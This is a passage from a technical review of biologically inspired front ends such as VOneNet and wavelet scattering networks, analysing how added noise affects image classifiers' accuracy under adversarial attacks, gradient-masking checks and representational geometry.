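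Half of the channels are simple cells, which keep positive filter outputs and set negative ones to zero. A simple cell responds only when the light and dark parts of the image line up with its filter's stripes. The other half are complex cells, whose response is √((c₁² + c₂²)/2), where c₁ and c₂ are the outputs of two filters with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart. This response changes little when the pattern shifts slightly.

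### How much noise the units receive

The VOneBlock adds Gaussian noise with variance equal to the mean spike count to imitate the near-Poisson variability of V1 neurons. True Poisson counts are whole numbers, which would break the gradients and hide the network's weaknesses from an attacker.

To set the variance, the model has to convert the activity of each unit into spikes. It does this with a scale a and an offset b, chosen so that the average unit matches V1 neurons over a window of 25 milliseconds. In that time the neurons fired 0.324 spikes on average in response to an image and 0.073 spontaneously. The model adds the noise on the spike scale and then converts the result back, so a unit with activity z produces

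z + ξ · √(az + b) / a,

where ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give the default constants in the published code as a = 0.35 and b = 0.07. For a silent unit, the standard deviation of the noise is √0.07 / 0.35, or about 0.76. For a unit with an activity of 1, it is √0.42 / 0.35, or about 1.85. The activity has to reach about 3 before it exceeds the standard deviation of its own noise.

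Many simple cells are silent for any given image, and the offset ensures that they receive noise too.

The noise is so strong because the time window is short. A neuron that averages 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds has a standard deviation of 0.57, or 1.8 times its mean. Over 200 milliseconds, the average response is 1.38 spikes and the standard deviation is 1.17, which is less than the mean. Dapello and colleagues tried windows from 25 to 200 milliseconds and found only small effects on accuracy. They chose the shortest because it seemed to give slightly better accuracy under attack.

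Later layers can remove some of this noise by averaging. The VOneBlock turns the 150,528 values of an image into about 1.6 million values, each with independent noise, so units with similar filters give the back end several readings of the same feature. As the number of channels rose from 64 to 1,024, accuracy on clean and corrupted images improved, but white-box accuracy was highest with 64 or 128 channels. This may be because more channels allow more averaging, which has much the same effect as weaker noise.

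### Accuracy under attack

Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks with 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, averaging ten gradients per step for the noisy models. They used two budgets in each of three norms: 1/1020 and 1/255 in ℓ∞, 0.15 and 0.6 in ℓ2, and 40 and 160 in ℓ1. These budgets are small; an ordinary image file can't store a change of only 1/1020.

The main comparison was between ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, and VOneResNet50, the same network with a VOneBlock at the front. White-box accuracy is the average over the six attacks. Corruption accuracy is the average over 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, fog and compression, at five severity levels.

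| Model | White-box | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50 trained on noisy and restyled images | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |

The VOneBlock tripled white-box accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 points. It also raised white-box accuracy when Dapello and colleagues put it in front of two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S.

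The near tie with adversarial training is less impressive than it looks. The adversarially trained network starts from a lower clean accuracy and keeps 84 per cent of it under attack, while VOneResNet50 keeps 71 per cent. The adversarially trained network was also trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, four times the largest included in the average. At 4/255, VOneResNet50's accuracy is close to chance, and Su and Kempe measured only about 9 per cent accuracy for a smaller VOneNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In general, VOneResNet50 tolerates perturbations about four times as large as ResNet50 does for the same accuracy, which is a clear improvement on a very low baseline.

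The average gain on corruptions was small, but the effect varied widely by type of corruption. Accuracy rose by 16 points on pixelated images and by 10 on images blurred as if through frosted glass, but fell by 14 points on foggy images and by 10 on low-contrast ones.

### Checks for gradient masking

Because the VOneBlock is random, Dapello and colleagues had to show that the attack was getting useful gradients. Larger budgets lowered accuracy to zero, and attacks with more steps did more damage, though the effect levelled off after about 32 steps. Averaging ten gradients instead of using one lowered mean white-box accuracy from 52.8 to 51.1 per cent, and accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 from 36.4 to 30.3 per cent.

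Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised concerns about how the study had assessed robustness, so Dapello and colleagues added a section of stronger tests. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, searching over step sizes and using up to 128 gradients per step lowered the model's accuracy from about 29 to 26 per cent. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it by only another half a point, and restarting from several random points did not strengthen the attack. ResNet50 was 0.8 per cent accurate at the same budget. One reviewer supported publication but was still "somewhat skeptical", partly because nobody had a clear explanation of why the VOneBlock should help.

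These tests make it unlikely that noisy gradients account for most of the gain at small budgets. They don't rule out other kinds of failure, because every attack on the noisy model was a version of PGD. The tests did not check for two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe: successful attacks that ignore the gradient, and adversarial examples found by random search.

### Removing one component at a time

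Dapello and colleagues trained six variants of VOneResNet50, each with one change to the VOneBlock. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete model.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
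| Simple cells in place of complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Complex cells in place of simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Noise matters far more than anything else. Without it, white-box accuracy drops to 20.5 per cent, only 4.1 points above ResNet50. The separate attacks show an even sharper contrast at the larger budgets:

| Attack | Complete model | Trained and tested without noise |
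|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 1/1020 | 61.9% | 29.7% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 30.3% | 1.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 65.3% | 43.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 44.3% | 4.2% |
| ℓ1, 40 | 64.2% | 40.5% |
| ℓ1, 160 | 40.4% | 3.9% |

Fixed V1 filters alone provide almost no defence against the stronger attacks. However, the noise lowers the model's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

The filters' exact properties seem to matter little under adversarial attack. Drawing them uniformly from the same range, instead of copying the distributions found in monkeys, did not change white-box accuracy beyond the margin of error. The properties matter more for ordinary image corruptions. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, repeated the comparison with noise-free VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Uniform sampling lowered accuracy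 on corrupted images by a relative 8.7 per cent, and the biological version did better on all 15 kinds of corruption. Barbulescu and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling produces too many small filters tuned to fine detail, which respond strongly and have a large influence on later layers. They did not test the models against adversarial attacks, so the result supports copying V1 only for ordinary corruptions.

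Removing the fine filters lowered white-box accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.7, so the network kept about the same share of its clean accuracy under attack as before. Blocking fine detail at the front end therefore did not make the network more resistant to attack, even though adversarial perturbations often contain fine patterns.

The noise doesn't have to scale with each unit's activity either. In their later study of stochastic networks, Dapello, Feather and colleagues trained a VOneResNet50 with Gaussian noise of the same strength in every unit, matched to the average level in the original. It was only marginally less robust than the original under PGD with eight gradients per step. The robustness seems to depend on strong noise after the filters, whether or not the variance of that noise grows with the mean as it does in the cortex.

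### Filters and noise together

Dapello and colleagues tested whether noise is enough by itself by adding V1 noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, during both training and inference. They measured the average of white-box and corruption accuracy, which is 27.6 per cent for ResNet50 without noise and 45.6 per cent for VOneResNet50. Adding noise alone achieved less than half of this 18-point gain.

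The V1 filters score about 31 per cent without noise, and adding noise raises this by about 14.5 points. According to Dapello and colleagues, that is more than double what the same noise adds to ResNet50. The separate gains from the filters and the noise therefore add up to less than 11 points, so at least 7 points of the total 18-point gain appear only when the two are combined.

Accuracy is a poor scale for judging whether the filters and the noise make each other more effective, because small gains in robustness barely change it when nearly every attack succeeds. Suppose that every image has a breaking point, the smallest budget at which an attack on it succeeds. In an ordinary network, let the typical breaking point be a quarter of the tested budget, with a bell-shaped spread whose standard deviation is one doubling. About 2 per cent of images survive the attack. If either the filters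 or the noise alone doubles every breaking point, 16 per cent survive. With both, the typical breaking point equals the budget and 50 per cent survive. Adding the separate gains would predict only 30 per cent, even though neither component has made the other more effective.

The two networks differ in more than the shape of their filters. The VOneBlock's filters are fixed, while ResNet50 learns its first layer, so training can strengthen the signal relative to the noise. ResNet50's first block also has 64 channels, compared with 512 in the VOneBlock. The experiment shows that noise helps more after the VOneBlock's filters than after a learned first layer, but not which difference is responsible.

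A recent experiment with simpler parts found a similar interaction. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added Gaussian noise to the pixels and used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness and so smooths an image without blurring its edges. They argue that the two methods stop different attacks. Random noise pushes an attacked image back out of a thin region of wrong answers but not out of a wide one, while a filter corrects perturbations that end far from natural images but not those that stay close to them. Their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks of about 8/255 were:

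| Attack | No defence | Filter | Noise | Filter, then noise | Noise, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.2% | 1.0% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 36.5% |
| PGD with gradient averaging | 0.2% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 18.9% |

With noise first, the combination beat the sum of the separate gains on four of the six perturbations tested. With the filter first, as in VOneNet, it exceeded that sum by only about 2 points in these two attacks. Gradient averaging also roughly halved the accuracy of every noisy model, so much of the apparent benefit under plain PGD came from misleading gradients. On Imagenet10, a ten-class set of larger pictures, noise alone did about as well as the combination. The results therefore support an interaction, but unevenly, and the undefended model's accuracy of 0.2 per cent raises the same problem of scale as in the VOneNet study.

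### Switching the noise off

To separate the effects of noise during training and inference, Dapello and colleagues removed the noise from a trained VOneResNet50 during both the attack and the final classification. The model was then deterministic, but it kept more than half of its improvement over ResNet50.

The full improvement is 34.7 points, which puts the white-box accuracy of the silenced model above 33.7 per cent. The variant trained without noise has the same design and is also deterministic, but it reaches only 20.5 per cent. The difference of at least 13 points must come from what the back end learned during training with noise. This fits the mathematics of training with noise, which favours functions that change slowly as the features change.

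With the noise removed, neither random gradients nor noise hiding the perturbation can explain the robustness that remained. Just under half of the improvement disappeared, and the reason for that is less clear. Inference noise may have hidden small perturbations from later layers, or it may have made the attack's gradients less reliable. Dapello, Feather and colleagues later found that responses to clean and slightly perturbed images overlap, which supports the first explanation for small perturbations.

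A deterministic model can still mask its gradients, for example through extreme scores that leave the loss almost flat. Dapello and colleagues therefore also used the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and follows the decision boundary towards the original. The model's accuracy was nearly the same under this attack as under PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255. This makes masking near the original image less likely but doesn't rule it out, because both attacks rely on gradients.

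The result is also limited to small budgets. The Brendel and Bethge attack started from 500 adversarial images that PGD had made at 8/255, so the silenced model has adversarial examples at that size. Noise during training may move adversarial examples further from the original image without protecting the network against an attacker with a standard budget.

Training with noise is not always enough either. The fourth network in the first table of results trained on restyled pictures and on images with added noise, which a second network adjusted to cause as many errors as possible. Its white-box accuracy was less than a percentage point above ResNet50's. That noise differed from VOneNet's in position, strength and structure, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains the difference in accuracy.

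### V1 match without noise

The noise-free variant also weakens the argument that matching V1 makes a network robust. VOneResNet50 explains 37.5 per cent of the variance in the V1 recordings, more than any of the networks with standard training and about as much as the adversarially trained ones. Removing the noise hardly changes this score. This is unsurprising, because the score measures how well a model predicts differences between images, and random variation between repeats of the same image does not improve those predictions.

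Robustness, however, falls sharply when the model trains and runs without noise. Average accuracy under the three weak attacks that Dapello and colleagues used for their correlation drops from 63.8 to 38.0 per cent. Two models can therefore match V1 equally well and differ by 26 points under attack. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between V1 match and robustness is far from settled. Their correlation led them to build the VOneBlock, but most of its protection depends on noise, a property of V1 that barely affects their measure of similarity.

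## Repeating the experiment with stronger attacks and other filters

Dapello and colleagues found most of VOneNet's advantage at perturbation budgets of 1/255 or less. Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and found that it gave little protection. They then replaced its V1 filters with a general-purpose filter bank from signal processing, followed by plain Gaussian noise. This gave considerably more protection but greatly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

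### The VOneBlock at 8/255

Su and Kempe used a small network with three convolutional layers and a final layer that scores the ten classes. They replaced the first layer with the VOneBlock and trained the rest on ordinary images. Their attack took 20 PGD steps of 2/255 and averaged ten gradients at each step. To separate the effect of the filters from that of the noise, they also trained a network with a noiseless VOneBlock and one with fixed random filters in place of the V1 filters.

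| Model | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with neuronal noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Random filters with neuronal noise | 68.3% | 0.07% |
| Random filters without noise | 68.7% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary network with adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% |

A model that guessed at random would keep 10 per cent accuracy under any attack, so 9.5 per cent is a poor result. The comparison with adversarial training is also clearer than in the original study. The two models have almost the same clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained one is more than three times as accurate under attack.

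Su and Kempe concluded that the VOneBlock provides robustness only as a whole, not through its filters or its noise alone. The evidence that the filters alone do not provide robustness is strong, because a second set of attacks reduced the accuracy of the noise-free VOneBlock to zero.

The evidence about the noise is weaker. Neuronal noise lowered the clean accuracy of the random-filter network by only 0.4 points, compared with 5.8 points for the VOneBlock, so it may have barely disturbed the random features. Plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 lowered the random-filter network's accuracy by 4.1 points. This larger drop is hard to explain, since by the VOneBlock's formula even a silent unit receives neuronal noise with a standard deviation of 0.76. The attack budget also weakens the evidence, because it is hard to judge separate components by accuracy when nearly every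 attack succeeds.

### The strength of the noise and its shape

Su and Kempe also tried simpler kinds of noise after the V1 filters. With Gaussian noise of the same strength in every unit, accuracy under PGD attack was at most 0.05 per cent. With noise whose variance equalled each unit's activity, but without the scaling that converts activity into spikes, accuracy was 0.7 per cent. They concluded that the scaling and the dependence on activity both seem necessary.

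However, the simpler noise was also much weaker. The plain noise had standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.35. Under the VOneBlock's formula, a unit with the average response of 0.324 spikes receives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6, nearly five times that of the strongest plain noise. The unscaled noise was weaker than neuronal noise too, with about a third of its variance in active units and none in silent ones.

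Neuronal noise lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points, while none of the simpler kinds lowered it by more than 1.4, which also suggests that neuronal noise was stronger. The results are therefore what one would expect if only the strength of the noise mattered. A fair test of its shape would use plain noise with a standard deviation of around 1.6, or whatever level reduces clean accuracy as much as neuronal noise does. When Dapello, Feather and colleagues matched the average strength on ImageNet, plain noise worked almost as well as neuronal noise.

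### The wavelet scattering transform

The replacement filter bank was the wavelet scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012. A wavelet is a short burst of waves with a particular scale and direction. The transform slides each wavelet ψ₁ over the image x, takes the absolute value of the result and blurs it with a smooth window φ:

S₁ = | x ∗ ψ₁ | ∗ φ,

where ∗ stands for sliding a filter over an image. The absolute value is needed because the peaks and troughs of a wave would otherwise cancel out in the blur. S₁ records how much of a given pattern each region contains, but not exactly where it lies, so it changes little when the image shifts slightly.

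The blur also removes information about how the strength of the pattern varies within a region. To recover some of this, the transform applies a second, coarser wavelet before blurring:

S₂ = | | x ∗ ψ₁ | ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ.

On CIFAR-10 the output has 243 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, 81 for each colour. These 81 channels correspond to wavelets at two scales and in eight directions, which give one blurred copy of the image, 16 channels of the first kind and 64 of the second.

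This front end resembles the VOneBlock more than the paper's title, *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, suggests. The usual wavelets are similar to Gabor filters. They come in pairs a quarter of a cycle apart, and the absolute value combines each pair in the same way as the VOneBlock's complex cells. But the transform needs no measurements from monkeys, and Su and Kempe tuned only the strength of the noise.

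| Noise after the scattering transform | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.04% |
| Plain, σ = 0.10 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Plain, σ = 0.15 | 50.8% | 24.0% |
| Plain, σ = 0.20 | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Plain, σ = 0.35 | 36.0% | 23.0% |
| Variance equal to activity | 58.6% | 4.1% |

Without noise, the scattering transform offers no protection either. With σ = 0.20 the network reaches its best PGD accuracy, 24.8 per cent, but misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. The version with σ = 0.10 is easier to compare with the earlier models because its clean accuracy is similar to theirs. Its accuracy under attack is about 11 points higher than the VOneBlock's and about 11 points lower than the adversarially trained network's.

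Better filters are only one possible reason for the scattering transform's advantage over the VOneBlock. The VOneBlock turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 524,288 noisy values, while the scattering transform produces only 15,552, so the later layers have less opportunity to average out the noise. The same plain noise, with σ = 0.35, lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points after the VOneBlock and by 40 points after the scattering transform. Su and Kempe did not test a VOneBlock with fewer channels or stronger noise, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

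The last row of the table is better evidence about the shape of the noise than the VOneBlock experiments, because the two kinds of noise lower clean accuracy by similar amounts. Noise with variance equal to activity leaves 4.1 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 20.7 per cent for plain noise with σ = 0.10, probably because nearly silent units receive almost no noise. Real neuronal noise might do better because of its offset, but Su and Kempe did not report results for a scattering network with such an offset.

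### When AutoAttack is weaker than PGD

Su and Kempe also ran the "rand" version of AutoAttack to check whether the robustness was genuine. This version averages 20 gradients per step, so it should do at least as much damage as ordinary PGD with ten, but it did less damage on the noisy models.

| Model | FGSM (one step) | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with neuronal noise | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
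| Random filters with neuronal noise | 5.8% | 0.07% | 11.3% |
| Scattering, σ = 0.15 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Scattering, σ = 0.20 | 26.2% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Scattering without noise | 6.0% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack left higher accuracy than PGD on all 14 noisy models in the study, but on none of the four models without noise. It also reduced accuracy less than FGSM on every noisy model. A sound attack of this kind should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM's single step of gradient ascent, so something in AutoAttack must have failed on the noisy models.

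One possible cause is that the attack keeps a perturbation after it has fooled the model once. That perturbation will fool a deterministic model every time, but its success against a random model may have depended on the noise sampled in that pass, and the model may classify the same image correctly on the next. This would explain why the problem appears only with noise, but Su and Kempe's results cannot confirm it.

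The accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on a model's robustness, so the lower figure for each model is the better estimate. By that measure, adversarial training, at 26.2 per cent, is more robust than the best scattering network at 24.8 and the VOneBlock at 9.5. AutoAttack alone would reverse this order, with the scattering network at 41.4 per cent, the VOneBlock at 27.6 and adversarial training still at 26.2.

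The noisy scattering network is probably less robust than its near tie with the adversarially trained model suggests. AutoAttack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 5 points more than PGD did, but the scattering network was never tested against a working attack of comparable strength. Su and Kempe also did not report whether averaging more than ten gradients would have lowered its accuracy further.

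A more recent result also depends on whether the attack averages gradients. Stalder and colleagues combined their noise and bilateral filter with adversarial training and reported 74.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.7 per cent for the best earlier model. AutoAttack with gradient averaging lowered their model's accuracy to 73.0 per cent, which removes its lead. For a smaller network with the same defence, averaging lowered accuracy from 67.2 to 62.4 per cent. That is still above the 58.3 per cent the network reached with adversarial training alone under standard AutoAttack. However, the true figure could be lower than 62.4 per cent if the averaged attack has the weakness seen in Su and Kempe's study.

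### Why the results differ from the original study

The perturbation budget explains most of the difference between Su and Kempe's results and those of Dapello and colleagues. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, retrained VOneResNet50 on ImageNet with slightly different filters and attacked it with 64 PGD steps and ten gradients per step. Its accuracy was 62.6 per cent at 1/1020 and 30.4 per cent at 1/255, within a percentage point of the original figures. Accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent at 4/255 and to zero at 16/255. The original result has been reproduced, but not yet by an independent group, since Marques also co-led the first study. The VOneBlock's failure at 8/255 is consistent with the original result.

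The dataset matters too, partly because the same change per value adds up to a longer perturbation in a larger image. A change of 1/255 per value can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.52 on a 224-pixel image, close to the 1.74 that 8/255 can reach on a CIFAR-10 image, so the two studies used attacks of similar size by this measure. But a larger image also has more pixels that show the object, so attacks of equal length are not necessarily equally hard to resist. Testing the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 would help to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the change per value, but Su and Kempe reported results only for 8/255.

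The V1 filters may also have been poorly suited to CIFAR-10's small images. Dapello and colleagues designed them for 224-pixel images, and at that scale the stripes in the coarsest filters repeat every 56 pixels, which is wider than a whole CIFAR-10 image. Researchers who adapted the VOneBlock to the 64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet reduced its simulated field of view from 8 degrees to 2, but Su and Kempe describe using the default settings. Even without noise, the V1 filters in their study had lower clean accuracy than random filters and were 12 points behind the scattering transform.

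The size of the gain depends on the back end. Piper and colleagues put a newer noisy front end before three different networks and attacked them at 1/255. Accuracy rose with all three: from 0.4 to 38.8 per cent with ResNet50, from 2.0 to 31.1 per cent with EfficientNet-B0, and from 0.7 to 19.0 per cent with the small network CORnet-Z. Su and Kempe's three-layer back end could therefore have lowered their figures. It probably also lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained baseline, which was much less accurate than the larger model that Mądry and colleagues trained.

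### Later front ends without noise

Some later work on VOneNet removed the noise and tested only ordinary image corruptions. Barbulescu and colleagues removed it so that they could compare filter distributions more easily. Their noise-free VOneNet with biological filters was 7.9 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet18 on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images.

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added a model of the stages before V1, the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. The model first adjusts each part of the image for its local brightness, then subtracts a broad average of the surroundings from a narrow average at the centre. One of its pathways also evens out the contrast. With a ResNet18 back end, this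 front end improved accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 12.7 per cent, or 18.1 per cent when a VOneBlock followed it.

The 2024 study also removed the VOneBlock's noise and left tests of noise at each stage for future work. Removing the noise was reasonable for ordinary corruptions, since it had slightly lowered the original VOneNet's accuracy on them. But neither study tested its models against adversarial attacks, so the gains they report are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

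### Later front ends with noise

The 2025 study restored the noise and added a second source. Its EVNets (early vision networks) add noise after the retinal stage and again after the VOneBlock. Neurons before the cortex are less variable than V1 neurons, so the first source is weaker. The designers set the second so that the total variance still matches the mean response. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under six attacks with small budgets, two in each norm.

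| Model | Average of six attacks | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 0.4% | 75.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | 50.5% | 30.4% | 72.9% |
| EVResNet50 | 53.8% | 38.8% | 70.5% |
| EVResNet50 with all its noise after the VOneBlock | 48.5% | 28.2% | 72.6% |
| EVResNet50 without the VOneBlock | 51.8% | 34.3% | 71.6% |

The fourth model has no noise at the retinal stage and stronger noise at the V1 stage to compensate. It is slightly less robust than VOneResNet50, so the retinal filters improve robustness to attack only when noise follows them directly. The last model has no V1 filters, only four retinal channels with noise, and it does a little better than VOneResNet50. This result, on ImageNet and at small budgets, supports Su and Kempe's finding that other filters can replace those of V1.

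Piper and colleagues checked for gradient masking much as the original study did. In a test on 500 images, averaging 64 gradients instead of 10 lowered accuracy only slightly, and adding steps stopped making the attack stronger after about 32. However, every attack was again a version of PGD, and none worked without gradients. The improvement is also still confined to small budgets, and at 4/255 EVResNet50 is 3.0 per cent accurate. Over the full set of 12 attacks, which includes larger budgets, it averages 28.3 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for an adversarially trained ResNet50.

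*Integrating Non-Classical Receptive Fields of the Primary Visual Cortex into CNNs* (Mohammed, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the noise. In V1, activity around a neuron's receptive field can weaken or strengthen its response. The model imitates this by dividing the noisy outputs of Gabor filters by a signal from the surroundings. The short conference abstract reports that the model outperforms VOneNet under strong PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet. It gives no accuracies and does not mention gradient averaging, so it is weak evidence that the change makes a noisy model more robust.

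A front end can also mask gradients without being random. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, built a fixed filter that imitates the electrical connections between neighbouring retinal cells. Simulated currents between the cells smooth the image before it reaches an ordinary network. Under PGD, three networks had accuracies between 44 and 68 per cent, and training them on images with random black and white specks raised the range to between 69 and 85 per cent.

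Those figures come from models in which no gradient passes back through the filter. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, the advantage disappeared. Two of their three networks trained on speckled images had already been less accurate under one-step FGSM than under PGD, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues describe. Gradient averaging would not have exposed this weakness, because the filter itself contains no noise to average out.

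## How noise changes the geometry of representations

Two networks can be equally accurate under attack, one because its features barely respond to a perturbation and the other because noise hides the response. To tell these cases apart, Dapello, Feather and colleagues measured the activity in each layer of several networks. They found that adversarial training keeps the response to a perturbation small, while noise makes the response to every image so variable that the effect of a weak perturbation is hard to distinguish from the noise. The evidence fits the idea that noise hides small perturbations, but the tests probably overstate how well it does so.

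### Clouds of activity

A layer with N units turns an image into N numbers, the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. If the image varies, or the layer is noisy, repeated measurements give a cloud of points, which the study calls a manifold. It examines two kinds:

- **Class clouds** contain the responses to different images of the same class. The study used 50 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes.
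- **Image clouds** contain the responses to a single image, which vary because of noise, perturbations or both. The study used 100 images with 50 perturbed versions of each.

Dapello and colleagues made the perturbed versions with one-step FGSM from random starting points, because PGD often arrived at the same perturbation several times.

They then measured how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Suppose a layer of N units holds P clouds, each labelled plus or minus at random. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can separate the two groups for most labellings. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes this as how tightly the clouds can be packed. For single points the capacity is 2, so 100 units can separate about 200 points. For clouds of 50 points it is at least 2/50, or 0.04, which is the capacity when the points in each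 cloud are unrelated.

The width of a cloud is its radius R times the square root of its dimension D, both measured on the parts of the cloud that constrain the boundary. A cloud with radius 0.5 in 16 dimensions has a width of 2, and so does a cloud with radius 1 in 4 dimensions. If the clouds lie in random positions, the capacity α depends roughly on the width κ alone:

1/α = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ,

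where φ is the standard normal density. A width of 0 gives a capacity of 2, a width of 1 gives 0.52 and a width of 2 gives 0.20. Capacity also falls when the centres of the clouds lie in similar directions.

Overlap compares the clouds of clean and attacked activity for the same image. A linear classifier is trained on 80 per cent of the points to tell the two apart and tested on the rest. The overlap is its test error rate divided by 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing. It is 1 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0 if it makes no mistakes.

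### How the clouds grow through the layers

The main comparison covered an ordinary ResNet50, a ResNet50 with adversarial training at 4/255, VOneResNet50, and a VOneResNet50 with plain Gaussian noise. PGD attacks at 1/1020 and 1/255 widened the class clouds in the last layer before the scores, most in the ordinary network, less in the noisy ones and least in the adversarially trained one. Capacity in this layer predicted accuracy across all the networks and attack strengths, so the class clouds mostly confirm the accuracy results.

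With perturbations of 8/255, the cloud around an image kept roughly the same width through the layers of the adversarially trained network. It widened in the ordinary network and in both noisy ones. In the noisy networks, the clouds also became heavily entangled as soon as the noise entered.

By this measure alone, the noisy networks would look fragile. But noise also spreads out the responses to unperturbed images, so Dapello and colleagues divided the capacity of the attacked clouds by that of the clean clouds in the same network. The clean capacities were:

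| Network | Right after the noise | Last layer before the scores |
|---|---|---|
| VOneResNet50 | 0.132 | 0.909 |
| VOneResNet50 with Gaussian noise | 0.272 | 1.012 |
| Any network without noise | 2 | 2 |

For small attack budgets, the ratio stayed stable in the noisy networks but fell in the ordinary one. Weak attacks therefore made the noisy clouds no harder to separate than noise alone did.

The ratio makes noisy networks look better than they should in the early layers, because capacity cannot fall below 0.04. Right after the VOneBlock's noise, the ratio is always at least 0.30, whereas in a network without noise it can drop to 0.02. The comparison is fairer in the last layer, where the minimum ratio for VOneResNet50 is about 0.04. The ratio also doesn't measure a cloud's position, which an attack could change without changing the cloud's capacity.

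In control experiments, every network received the same random perturbations in place of its own adversarial ones, and the pattern was largely unchanged. The differences therefore come from the networks rather than the particular images used, but they reflect sensitivity to small changes in general, not just to attacks.

In the other control, a VOneResNet50 without noise behaved like the ordinary ResNet50, while a ResNet50 with noise after its first block behaved like the VOneNets. Yet in the original ablations, adding noise to an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of VOneNet's gain in accuracy. A stable ratio therefore indicates noise, but it does not determine how robust a network is.

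### Gaussian noise in place of neuronal noise

In the Gaussian version of VOneResNet50, Dapello and colleagues gave every unit noise with a standard deviation equal to the mean activity of all units in the VOneBlock on a set of natural images. This version was nearly as robust as the original and also had similar geometry.

This matches the noise to the average signal rather than to the average neuronal noise. With the constants in the published VOneNet code, the mean activity is about 0.7, while neuronal noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6 in a unit with an average response. The Gaussian noise may therefore have been weaker as well as simpler. The clean capacities in the table also suggest this, since the Gaussian version's capacity is twice the original's right after the noise. By the last layer the two capacities are close, so the exact size of the clouds at the front end seems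 to matter little for robustness.

### Overlap of clean and attacked activity

To test directly whether noise hides an attack, Dapello and colleagues measured the overlap right after the noise in three networks. They took 1,000 samples of each of 20 images for a small CIFAR-10 VOneNet with 64 channels and Gaussian noise. They took 5,000 samples of each of 10 ImageNet images for VOneResNet50 and of each of 10 sound clips for their speech network.

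In all three networks, the overlap between clean and attacked activity fell as the attack budget grew, and so did accuracy. This is expected if noise hides small perturbations but not large ones.

For Gaussian noise and a single fixed perturbation, the expected overlap follows from the earlier bound on distinguishability. If the perturbation shifts the features by k standard deviations of the noise, the best classifier is linear and the overlap is 2(1 − Φ(k/2)). The overlap is 0.62 for a shift of one standard deviation, 0.32 for two and 0.05 for four.

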